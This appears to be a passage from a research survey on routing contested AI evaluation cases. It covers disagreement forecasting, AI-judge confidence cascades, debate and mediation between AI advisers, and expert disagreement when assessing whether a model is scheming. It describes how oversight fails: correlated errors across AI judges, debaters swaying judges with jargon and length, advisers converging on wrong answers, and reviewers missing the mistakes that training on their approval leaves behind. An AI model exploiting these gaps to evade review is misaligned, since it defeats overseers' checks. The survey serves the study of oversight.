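van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, first choose an item and then choose one person to rate it. One of their rules looks for the rater who has most often given whichever label is rarest so far. Another favors the rater whose past items least resemble the new one, and a third favors the rater whose record differs most from everyone else's.

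The most relevant data are 990 conversations with a chatbot that 172 people rated for safety, with about 73 ratings per conversation. Choosing one rater at a time used 30% to 38% fewer ratings than training on all of them. Standard active learning, which collected every available rating of each conversation it chose, used only 0.1% fewer. But picking raters at random used 37% fewer, so nearly all of the benefit came from not collecting all 73 or so ratings of the same conversation.

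Choosing raters carefully helped a little with dissenters. For the tenth of raters whose ratings the model predicted worst, F1 was 18.4 with the best combination of selection rules, 16.7 with random raters and 12.3 after training on all the data. The experiment shows little about which conversations to choose, because under the study's rule for batch sizes, each round would have covered every conversation in the training set.

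The method helped less when there were few ratings per item to choose from. On the same dehumanizing question that Baumler and colleagues used, with about three ratings per comment, it did no better than standard active learning. Choosing uncertain comments again worked less well than choosing comments at random. The rules for choosing raters saved 50% to 63% of the ratings when combined with random selection of comments, but only 3% to 8% when combined with uncertainty sampling, and the predictions were about equally accurate.

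Seeking out unusual raters can also exaggerate disagreement. By the end of training, selecting raters at random had produced about the right level of disagreement for 64% of the chatbot conversations. The rule that favored the most unusual raters had done so for only 17%, mostly because it overstated the disagreement. A forecaster trained on those ratings would probably flag too many cases.

### Relabel an old item or label a new one?

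A separate line of research is about whether the next label should go to a new item or to one already labeled. It generally treats disagreement as error, so a second label is useful because the first may be wrong.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, showed that uncertainty sampling can get stuck on one item when relabeling is allowed. Suppose three people agree on an item's label, but the classifier is uncertain about it. Uncertainty sampling selects the item for a fourth label, which matches the others. The majority label hasn't changed, so retraining produces the same classifier, and uncertainty sampling selects the same item for a fifth label.

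Their alternative, impact sampling, estimates how many of the classifier's predictions would change if an item's label changed, and picks the item with the largest effect. One more vote can't overturn two matching ones, so a naive version would assign no value to a third vote. They therefore estimate the effect of overturning the label and divide it by the number of votes needed.

Impact sampling clearly beat uncertainty sampling on simulated labels that were wrong 25% of the time. With real human labels, it did significantly better on a set of 2,000 sentences but not on 3,937 images of galaxies. It also took about 26 seconds to choose each sentence, roughly as long as a person would take to label one.

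The same researchers had argued in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (2014) that classifiers often do better with one noisy label on each of many items than with several labels on fewer items. Goh and Mueller found more reason to relabel in *ActiveLab* (2023). Their method combines the classifier's prediction with the raters' labels to estimate how likely each item's current label is to be correct, then requests another label where the estimate is lowest. An item that already has many conflicting labels gets less priority than it would if ranked by label quality alone, because one more label is unlikely to settle it. On robot sensor data with simulated errors, allowing relabeling never hurt and seemed vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

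These methods suit factual questions, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose, but they would treat the 40% who object to the pet answer as mistaken. Goh and Mueller also give more weight to raters who tend to agree with others. This helps filter out careless work but would discount a small community with consistently different views.

### Choosing preference pairs for reward models

For a reward model, the equivalent question is which pairs of answers people should compare. According to *CoAct* (2026), the usual methods select prompts where the language model's output has high entropy, select pairs where the model is least certain which answer people will prefer, or combine the two. Selecting uncertain pairs may waste ratings, because Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that many of those pairs will be ties.

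Recent studies give little reason to expect large gains from active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared the combined rule with random selection on equal budgets and found random selection hard to outperform. It used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes its own selection method, predicts that different methods will perform about equally well on very noisy preference data.

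The clearest warning comes from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which trained reward models for simulated control tasks. Its main experiments used an artificial judge that always preferred the behavior with the higher true reward. With real preferences from a crowd, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. None of them learned the crowd's preferences very well either, so the test doesn't show whether a model designed for several raters would benefit, which the researchers leave to future work.

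*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists many other selection methods, including one that models how expert each labeler is. This method could help when people disagree because some missed an error, but it would not help when they differ in taste.

### What carries over to oversight

These experiments all measure the quality of a trained model, and none tests whether sending a case to more people led to a better decision about that case. Training the model and deciding the case can call for different ratings. If the task model correctly predicts a 60-40 split on the pet answer, DAAL gives no reason to request another rating, but a company may still need someone to decide whether its chatbot should give that answer. It therefore makes sense to budget separately for ratings that train the forecaster and ratings that settle cases.

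The most useful lesson for training the forecaster is to start with a random sample and collect several ratings of each item. On the question about respect, 100 comments with three ratings each were enough to make DAAL's entropy forecasts useful. Those 300 ratings would use less than a third of the company's daily budget of 1,000 extra ratings. A router would probably need more, since Venire's forecasts were weak even after training on tens of thousands of comments. Random selection also performs well enough that a company should test any more sophisticated selection rule against it.

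Almost all of the evidence comes from replaying stored labels, which leaves out much of what happens when people do the work, such as raters getting tired or being unavailable. Baumler and colleagues note that the ratings they used had already passed quality checks, and that a real project would need extra steps to separate disagreement from carelessness.

In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology, 63 of whom had used active learning. Of those 63, 59% named hard cases as a practical obstacle and 56% named working with several raters. The sample leans toward academics and Europeans, and the team specifically invited researchers who had published on active learning, so the figures may not be typical.

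Many projects also discarded the information needed to forecast disagreement. The survey covered the most recent projects of 48 people who had used active learning with human raters. In 15 of the projects, no item had more than one label. Of the other 33 teams, six deleted items that raters disagreed about and 14 assigned one of two labels.

Hard cases were still useful for improving the labeling scheme. In 21 of the 48 projects, difficult examples that came up during labeling led the team to change the scheme, for instance by adding a category. Twelve of those teams then relabeled their earlier items. For a company, a few ratings that expose an unclear rule could be more useful than many ratings collected under it.

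## Is predicted disagreement a better signal than an AI judge's own confidence?

Most of the routers described so far depend on forecasts of how people would vote, and good forecasts require items that several people have already rated. A simpler method is to let an AI judge decide the cases it is confident about and escalate the rest. A developer can measure the judge's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to its verdict, by asking it to rate its confidence as a number, or by running it many times on the same case and counting how often it gives the same verdict.

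### Where the two signals disagree

Confidence and predicted disagreement can each be high or low, which gives four kinds of case.

| Judge's confidence | Predicted disagreement | Example | Router using confidence | Router using disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | An answer that gives Canberra as the capital of Australia | Accepts | Accepts |
| High | High | The pet answer | Accepts | Flags |
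| Low | Low | An answer that gives the date of an obscure battle | Flags | Accepts |
| Low | High | A joke about a religion, with slang the judge doesn't recognize | Flags | Flags |

A disagreement router flags the pet answer but accepts the judge's verdict on the date of the battle, even though that verdict may be wrong. A confidence router does the reverse, flagging the date and accepting the verdict on the pet answer.

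How often the routers differ depends on what the judge is confident about. A judge can be 100% confident of the majority view on the pet answer, but it should be at most 60% confident when predicting one random rater's vote. Confidence about a single rater's vote is a forecast of agreement, so a router that used it would flag the pet answer too.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version of confidence routing with a statistical guarantee. Its judge picks the better of two answers.

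On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with human preferences 72% of the time, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 22 percentage points. Its label probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64, and its stated confidence did worse, at 0.55.

The team replaced these measures with five simulated raters. Each is the same model with a different prompt that contains five examples of human preferences. The judge's confidence in an answer is the average of the probabilities the five raters give it. If they give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.7, so the judge picks A with 70% confidence.

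This raised the AUROC to 0.72 and cut the gap to about 10 points. However, random preferences in the prompts produced an AUROC of 0.71, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts. Real preferences mattered more on a second dataset, of summaries, where the AUROC was 0.76 with real preferences and 0.73 with random ones.

Next, the developer chooses how confident the judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. Suppose the developer wants people to agree with at least 85% of accepted verdicts. It collects human preferences on 500 pairs and starts with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999. It counts how many accepted verdicts contradict the human preference, then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate to allow for chance. If the limit is below 15%, the developer tries a looser threshold. It stops when the limit goes above 15% and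 keeps the last threshold that passed.

For example, one threshold might accept 200 pairs, 20 of which contradict the human label. The observed rate is 10% and the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold passes. A looser threshold might accept 300 pairs with 39 contradictions. The observed rate of 13% meets the target, but the upper limit of about 16% does not, so this threshold fails. If the company uses a 90% confidence limit, the procedure has at least a 90% chance of choosing a threshold whose true rate meets the target.

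The last part is a cascade. A cheap model, Mistral-7B, judges each pair first. If its confidence is below a set threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo, each with its own threshold. If no model meets its threshold, the system gives no verdict. These models are now old, but the procedure works with any judge.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the target was 85% agreement with people. The cascade gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when judging every pair. On the summaries, the target was 90%, and the cascade gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs and again met the target in 91% of trials.

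At the Chatbot Arena rate, the company with 10,000 answers a day would still need people to review about 3,700 of them, but its budget covers only 1,000. Using five simulated raters also made the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With only one simulated rater, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo and still gave a verdict on 60.9% of pairs.

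### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new pairs come from the same mix as the labeled ones. It held in one realistic test of this assumption, where the labeled and new pairs contained answers from different chatbots. It also limits only the overall error rate among accepted verdicts. If the company accepts 6,320 verdicts and the judge is wrong on all 300 that concern medicines, those mistakes add less than 5 points to the error rate, so the company could still meet its target.

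The guarantee also covers agreement with one human label per pair. For the summaries, that label was the majority vote, so the judge gets full credit for matching the majority on a 60-40 pair. On Chatbot Arena, the label was a single person's vote, so a judge that sides with the majority on such a pair would still disagree with the label 40% of the time. To reach 85% agreement there, a router has to keep many of the pairs that divide people away from the judge.

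Jung and colleagues tested whether their measure of the judge's confidence picks up human disagreement by collecting three to five human ratings of Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of raters were in the majority on pairs where the judge gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% on pairs where it didn't. If every pair had three raters, those averages would mean that about 29% of the pairs with a verdict split 2-1, compared with about 56% of the rest. The confidence measure therefore picks up some human disagreement but misses a lot of it.

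Other measures of confidence seem to predict disagreement less well. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of an AI judge's possible scores with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2. The two were weakly correlated for helpfulness and correctness, and not correlated for verbosity, which was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' study.

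In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge and human raters decided which of two stories was more like a third. When the judge gave its highest confidence rating, it agreed with the most confident people 97% of the time and with the least confident only 67%. It gave that rating in most comparisons, so its confidence did little to identify the ones people found hard.

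### A cheap judge backed by a stronger one

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested confidence routing with much newer models. TypeSafe's JEV returns a probability for each permitted verdict, writes no explanation, and costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Astra. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, and the router averages the probabilities. If the preferred answer's average is at least 0.9, the router accepts the verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing JEV's output.

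The researchers chose this threshold on 96 pairs, before looking at the 1,610 test pairs. Most of the test pairs came from RewardBench, which covers ordinary questions about chat quality, safety and reasoning. The rest came from JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, mathematics and code.

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 1,340 | 270 |
| JEV verdicts accepted | 75% | 35% |
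| JEV's errors caught by escalation | 82% | 90% |
| Accuracy of JEV alone | 92.8% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy of GPT-6 Astra alone | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy of the combination | 93.7% | 92.2% |

Overall, the router accepted 68.5% of JEV's verdicts. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much. Over the complete benchmarks, when JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs.

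The saving shrinks when the cheap judge is weak. In a live test on 570 pairs from two harder sources, the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. The team chose thresholds for this test with a safety margin, much as Jung and colleagues had done. In simulations with about 100 labeled pairs, this kind of margin cut the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

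JEV made some of its mistakes with high confidence. Its confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. On long answers with no reference text to check against, JEV's average confidence was 91%, but it was right only 53.5% of the time. No confidence threshold would help there, because JEV's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

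Escalating to another AI can't fix an error that both models make. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. But across all the main benchmarks, the two models were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 items where JEV was 100% confident.

Shared errors are a bigger problem when the goal is to match human ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV and several language models on essays, dialogues and chatbot answers that people had already rated. On JEV's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. On all seven sets that used mainly graded scales, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Even with the best possible thresholds, passing JEV's uncertain cases to another AI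 judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

A stronger model can work out whether code runs or a sum is right, which probably explains why escalation corrected so many errors on JudgeBench. The model has no similar way to work out how people would rate an essay.

### Dividing the work between AI and people

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study shows how confidence routing can work when the escalated cases go to people. The AI was more accurate than the human majority overall (87.7% to 80.6%), but on the 280 sentences that went to people, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences produced about 30 more correct labels and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences it used for the test, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

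The researchers then tested nine ways for the AI to help people check sentences it had judged with low confidence. Without help, individual raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and quoted evidence did better on the first group, at 79.3%, and no worse on the second, at 64.0%.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong because they relied on it too much. A one-round debate, in which the AI argued for both verdicts, avoided this problem but didn't help when the AI was right.

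With the evidence-only version, the combined accuracy of AI and people reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Routing on confidence still reached 90.3% accuracy, higher than either the AI or people alone.

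A company that sends low-confidence cases to human reviewers should therefore be careful about showing them the judge's verdict, because these are the cases where the verdict is most likely to be wrong.

### Predicting which AI verdicts people would dispute

A router can also predict when the AI and a person will disagree without using the AI's confidence. Ehara (2026), in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, made such predictions for 10,004 English sentences that two experts had graded on a six-level difficulty scale. Two language models graded the same sentences.

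Ehara's method uses a separate, smaller model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that serves as its position in space. It then uses the two levels the AI assigned most often to find the direction from easier sentences to harder ones. If a sentence lies toward the easy end but the AI graded it as hard, the method flags it for another rating.

In Ehara's tests, the new method's AUROCs for conflicts with the first expert were 0.61 and 0.59 with the two language models, compared with 0.56 and 0.57 for the models' own label probabilities. For the second expert, the new method did no better than the probabilities, but it beat them for both experts on a measure that focuses on how many flags are correct. With one of the language models, its top 20 flagged sentences were all real conflicts with each expert, though the probabilities also got 16 and 19 out of 20 right.

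These conflicts differ from contested cases because they can arise even when people agree. If both experts grade a sentence as easy and the AI grades it as hard, the method should flag it.

Developers use similar methods to decide which preference pairs people should check. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI labels the pairs first, and a reward model trained on those labels helps identify the ones the AI probably got wrong. People correct these, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports matching the quality of fully human-labeled data with less than half of the human work. But the method sorts labels into right and wrong, so it doesn't distinguish a pair the AI mislabeled from one people disagree about. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send a reward model's uncertain comparisons to a stronger AI judge instead of to people.

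### Comparing and combining the signals

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two signals directly. For each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An AI judge predicted how the 100 people had split and stated its confidence. The router already had between 0 and 10 human labels for each pair, and it could send a tenth of the pairs for more labels.

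Lail tested several rules for choosing those pairs and measured how much closer the extra labels brought the estimated splits to the real ones, so higher numbers are better.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Judge's estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Largest predicted split | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Neither predicted disagreement nor stated confidence did better than random choice. The best rule estimates how far to trust the judge's forecast, given what the existing labels show. The judge was about equally reliable on all the pairs, so in practice this rule mostly chose the ones with few labels. (The version Lail had planned to use as the main test scored 12.7, which was not clearly better than using the predicted split.)

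Predicted disagreement may still be useful for finding contested cases. Lail's rules, like DAAL, are meant to improve estimates of how people split, not to find the cases that need a decision.

The results are worse for stated confidence, which is supposed to show when the judge is wrong. Lail also asked the judge to predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. When the description contained no information about the weighting, the judge predicted poorly but its average confidence was 91 out of 100. When the description gave strong information, its predictions were almost perfect but its average confidence was 15. The judge may have been confident that it had no reason to favor any side, but a router that relied on stated confidence would have accepted its worst predictions.

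For factual checks, a judge's confidence is probably the better signal, provided the developer has tested it against known answers. Results from Jain and colleagues and from JEV show that low confidence can reveal a judge's mistakes, even on questions that people would all answer the same way.

Predicted disagreement should do better than an AI judge's own confidence on contested judgments, as Wawer and Chudziak's comparison of five roles with five identical prompts suggests. But the advantage may be small in practice, because the best forecasts for chatbot answers in Zhang and colleagues' study had AUROCs of only about 0.6. None of these studies tested both kinds of router on the same chatbot answers with the same review budget.

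A router can also combine several signals. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a model to predict when an AI moderator would be wrong. The model used the moderator's label probabilities, its stated confidence and two special verdicts, one for inconclusive evidence and one for cases the policy doesn't clearly cover. This combination gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty. People sometimes disagree because a policy is unclear, so the second verdict might catch some contested cases, but the model is trained to predict the AI's errors rather than how people would split.

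Villate-Castillo and colleagues' moderation rule uses both kinds of signal, and either one alone is enough to add a case to the queue. The rule would therefore flag both the battle date and the pet answer, but it also makes the queue longer.

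## Where should a contested case be sent?

Where a contested case should go depends on why people disagree about it. The battle date and the pet answer may both end up in the review queue. A reference book can settle the date. For the pet answer, an expert on animal behavior could say whether a method of discipline works, but not how much distress to an animal is acceptable.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | Destination |
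|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater overlooks the word "not" | Another rater |
| Missing context | "Two tablets is fine", without the user's question | A search for the question, then a new rating |
| Technical difficulty | Whether two medicines interact | An expert |
| An unclear rule | A ban on "medical advice" that may or may not cover the dose on a packet | Whoever owns the rule |
| A claim that is hard to check | Whether a long report's sources support its conclusion | AI debate |
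| A conflict of values | Physical discipline of a pet | A representative panel, with a record of its split |

Sending a contested case to the wrong reviewers can do more harm than just wasting time. A panel can outvote the only rater who noticed a dosing error, and a single expert who rules on a conflict of values makes their own view company policy.

Sending a contested case to another rater is the simplest option, but it helps with only some causes of disagreement. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* reports a test on classifying the sentiment of tweets. Buying more labels for disputed tweets did not improve the classifier, but removing those tweets did. Most of the disputes presumably didn't come from slips that another rater would correct. Removing a contested case isn't always an option, though. A company still has to decide what its chatbot should tell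 a pet owner, for example, even when raters disagree.

Experts can't always settle a dispute either. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues note in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling* that low agreement is typical in expert fields whose criteria are partly subjective. A company that asks only one specialist doesn't learn whether another would agree, so it makes sense to ask two separately.

### Finding the cause

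A disagreement score doesn't show why raters disagree. A 60-40 split scores 0.48 whether the 40% misread the answer, didn't see the user's question, objected on principle or disliked the answer's length. Dislike of length is the most common cause in preference data.

A pipeline can collect more information by letting raters show how unsure they are. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked people to mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. Wide ranges mean that individual raters are unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Narrow ranges in different places mean that raters are sure but disagree.

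Suppose the scale runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for toxic. If one rater marks 0.1 to 0.3 and another marks 0.7 to 0.9, the average width is only 0.2 and the ranges don't overlap. If both mark 0.2 to 0.8, the average width is 0.6 and the ranges coincide. Asked for single ratings, the second pair might have chosen 0.3 and 0.7 and looked divided. (Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so the disagreement score is the overlap expected by chance minus the actual overlap. It is 0.2 for the first pair and −0.4 for the second.)

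Ambiguous items then get more context, and disputed items go to a discussion. Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 word pairs rated for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity. As context, they added an example sentence for each word or the comment that a Wikipedia comment replied to. Separate groups of workers discussed items they disagreed on and wrote new guidelines, which fresh raters then followed.

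Context reduced ambiguity by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments in the most ambiguous tenth of items. The new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments in the tenth with the most disagreement. Each tenth is only five of 50 items, and extreme scores tend to fall when new people rate the same items, so part of these reductions may be due to chance. But the mismatched remedy (guidelines for ambiguity, context for disagreement) produced no significant reduction in either case, so matching the remedy to the cause does seem to matter.

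Chen and Zhang also simulated a router that chose a remedy for each item. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly, partly because the router left at least 80% of items alone. Giving every comment its context reduced ambiguity but was followed by slightly more disagreement. This rise wasn't significant either, but Chen and Zhang suspect that once people understood the comments better, they found they disagreed about what counts as toxic. A pipeline should therefore supply missing context first, then check whether people still disagree.

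An oversight system can also ask raters why they disagree. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let people choose from six reasons: an unclear definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, details that others might miss, a need for expertise, and personal taste. Most of these correspond to a row of the table above. But raters can change their minds about the cause. In one task, 49% of people expected missing context to cause disagreement before they discussed the case, but only 24% blamed it afterwards.

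Collecting reasons also uses up ratings. If a company wants three ratings with reasons for each flagged item, its budget of 1,000 extra ratings covers 333 items and leaves nothing for the review itself. An AI judge could guess the cause from the text much more cheaply. Wawer and Chudziak's moderator roles offer one possible clue, since roles that give similar reasons but vote differently may be weighing values differently. The company would need to check such guesses against reasons from people. Carelessness is easier to test for. If a rater answers the same item differently a week later, the first answer may have been a slip or a guess.

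### Discussion among raters

Schaekermann and colleagues used their list of reasons in an experiment on which disputes people can settle by talking. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

Everyone first labeled items alone. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter, and each group discussed its item by text in two rounds. Afterwards, each person privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case as irresolvable. A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

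The analysis covers 308 groups, a third of which had shrunk to two people with opposing views. The paper doesn't report what share of all cases were resolved. Among 136 groups that started split 2-1, about half ended with everyone on the majority's side, while the rest either stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's answer. Workers had some incentive to agree, because the researchers offered a bonus when the whole group gave the expert answer.

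Groups were less likely to agree when people called the case subjective, blamed an unclear definition or saw contradictory evidence. In the study's statistical model, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high when everyone in a group called the case subjective as when nobody did. The odds were a little under a quarter as high for an unclear definition or contradictory evidence.

However, people gave these reasons after the discussion, so some groups may have judged their case subjective because they had failed to agree. A router must use the reason before any discussion, when it may be a weaker guide.

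Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree than those where one person wrote much more than the others, and groups of three were less likely to agree than pairs. The task made no significant difference to whether groups agreed, although the sarcasm task produced more disagreement at the start.

Discussion made people more accurate on the 25 sentences about places for which the correct answer was known. Asking people to reconsider on their own, or showing them how others had voted, had no detectable effect, though only about 25 people took part in each of these versions. When a group agreed, it was more likely to be right if its members had blamed missing context and less likely if they thought the case needed expertise. This is a good reason to send technical questions to an expert instead of having nonexperts discuss them until they agree.

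Chen and Zhang's later experiment supports being selective about which cases to discuss. The guidelines that came out of the discussions helped on the most disputed items but had no significant effect across the full set. The experiment isn't a replication, because the people who discussed the items were not the ones who rated them afterwards.

When raters disagree over values, agreement may not be the right goal. If raters who object to punishing pets give in to a confident talker, the company's records will show a consensus that doesn't exist outside the panel. To avoid this, the company can collect votes before and after the discussion. It should also choose panel members who reflect the people its decision will affect, and record the split and the minority's reasons along with the majority's verdict.

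### AI debate

Debate suits claims that a rater would struggle to check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each trying to expose flaws in the other's case, and a judge picks the winner. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. For comparison, judges also heard from a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen answer and was therefore wrong half the time.

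Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Skeptics and mainstream judges gained about equally from debate, by 7.0 and 6.9 points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser, but about half of that gap arose because the adviser misled them. Among skeptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

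Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that their AI adviser was usually right. This is more realistic than an adviser that is wrong half the time, which is easy to outperform. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly, across law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, could lead people to accept the AI's mistakes.

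In one study, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with an AI. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. That half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have been right 75% of the time. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't.

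In another study, 106 freelancers saw the AI's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Afterward they were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by the AI, but it didn't help. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others.

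These results suggest using debate selectively. If an AI judge is right on 95% of items, presenting both sides of every item would rarely change anything. A good router should flag the items that the judge gets wrong more often, where hearing the other side helps. Jain and colleagues' one-round debate showed a similar pattern.

Debaters can also win on style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 human judges and found that rhetorical tactics such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

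All of these experiments used questions with correct answers. The COVID-19 claims were controversial, but scientific evidence could settle them. A debate about the pet answer would only show which side one judge found more persuasive.

### Having AI advisers settle their own dispute

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with something closer to mediation. Two AI advisers start with different answers. In each round they look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and then each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker AI judge gives the final answer.

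The test of mediation used 620 difficult exam questions where one adviser started out right and the other wrong. Judges were correct 62.1% of the time on average after mediation, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The gain was 21.3 percentage points with one pair of advisers but only 4.3 with the other.

The judges contributed very little to this. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on which adviser gave way. Trusting the better adviser on each set of questions would have scored 64.6%. Judging from these figures, roughly 35% of the disputes ended with both advisers agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

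Stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate, probably because they could follow the arguments and learn from the conflict. Mediation also assumes that both advisers are trying to find the truth.

For routing, finding the point on which two advisers disagree may be more useful than getting them to agree. If they disagree about an answer because one thinks a medicine is unsafe with alcohol, the company can ask a pharmacist whether it is. But if they discuss the pet answer until they agree, the case will leave the queue even though people are still as divided about it as before.

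### When experts disagree about part of a task

Some outputs are too large to judge in one piece, such as a report arguing that a new AI system is safe. A common proposal is to split the task into smaller questions, have people judge those, and combine the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that experts will still disagree about some of the smaller questions. One such question is how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Splitting the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds for alignment research.

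Escalation can help with a question that visibly divides experts, but the company should first check whether the answer would affect its decision. Suppose a safety report puts the chance that a model is scheming at 2%, and five experts split 3-2 on whether one of its experiments is relevant. If leaving out that experiment raises the estimate to 2.5%, the company can record the split and move on. If it raises the estimate to 15%, the release decision may depend on one expert's vote, and running a better experiment would help more than asking a sixth expert.

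Bowkis and colleagues also warn that pieces of evidence can share a weakness. Ten papers may look like independent support for a model's safety but all rely on one assumption about how models behave. If experts disagree about that assumption, escalating each paper separately would waste the experts' time and make the evidence look more independent than it is. The company should escalate the assumption once and work out how the answer affects all ten papers.

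Sending a case to experts helps little when they agree on the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgment on these tasks to be systematically flawed, and they expect reviewers to share many of the same biases. Training on human approval makes this worse because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. A router that predicts expert disagreement would have no basis for flagging those mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think better-trained judges and structured discussion are unlikely to be enough.

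### Revising the rule

A dispute caused by an unclear rule will recur on similar items until someone changes the rule. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators have to use their own discretion to rank a model's answers.

Disagreement among AI models can help find these rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used it to look for problems in OpenAI's model spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models answered, and an AI scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these scores.

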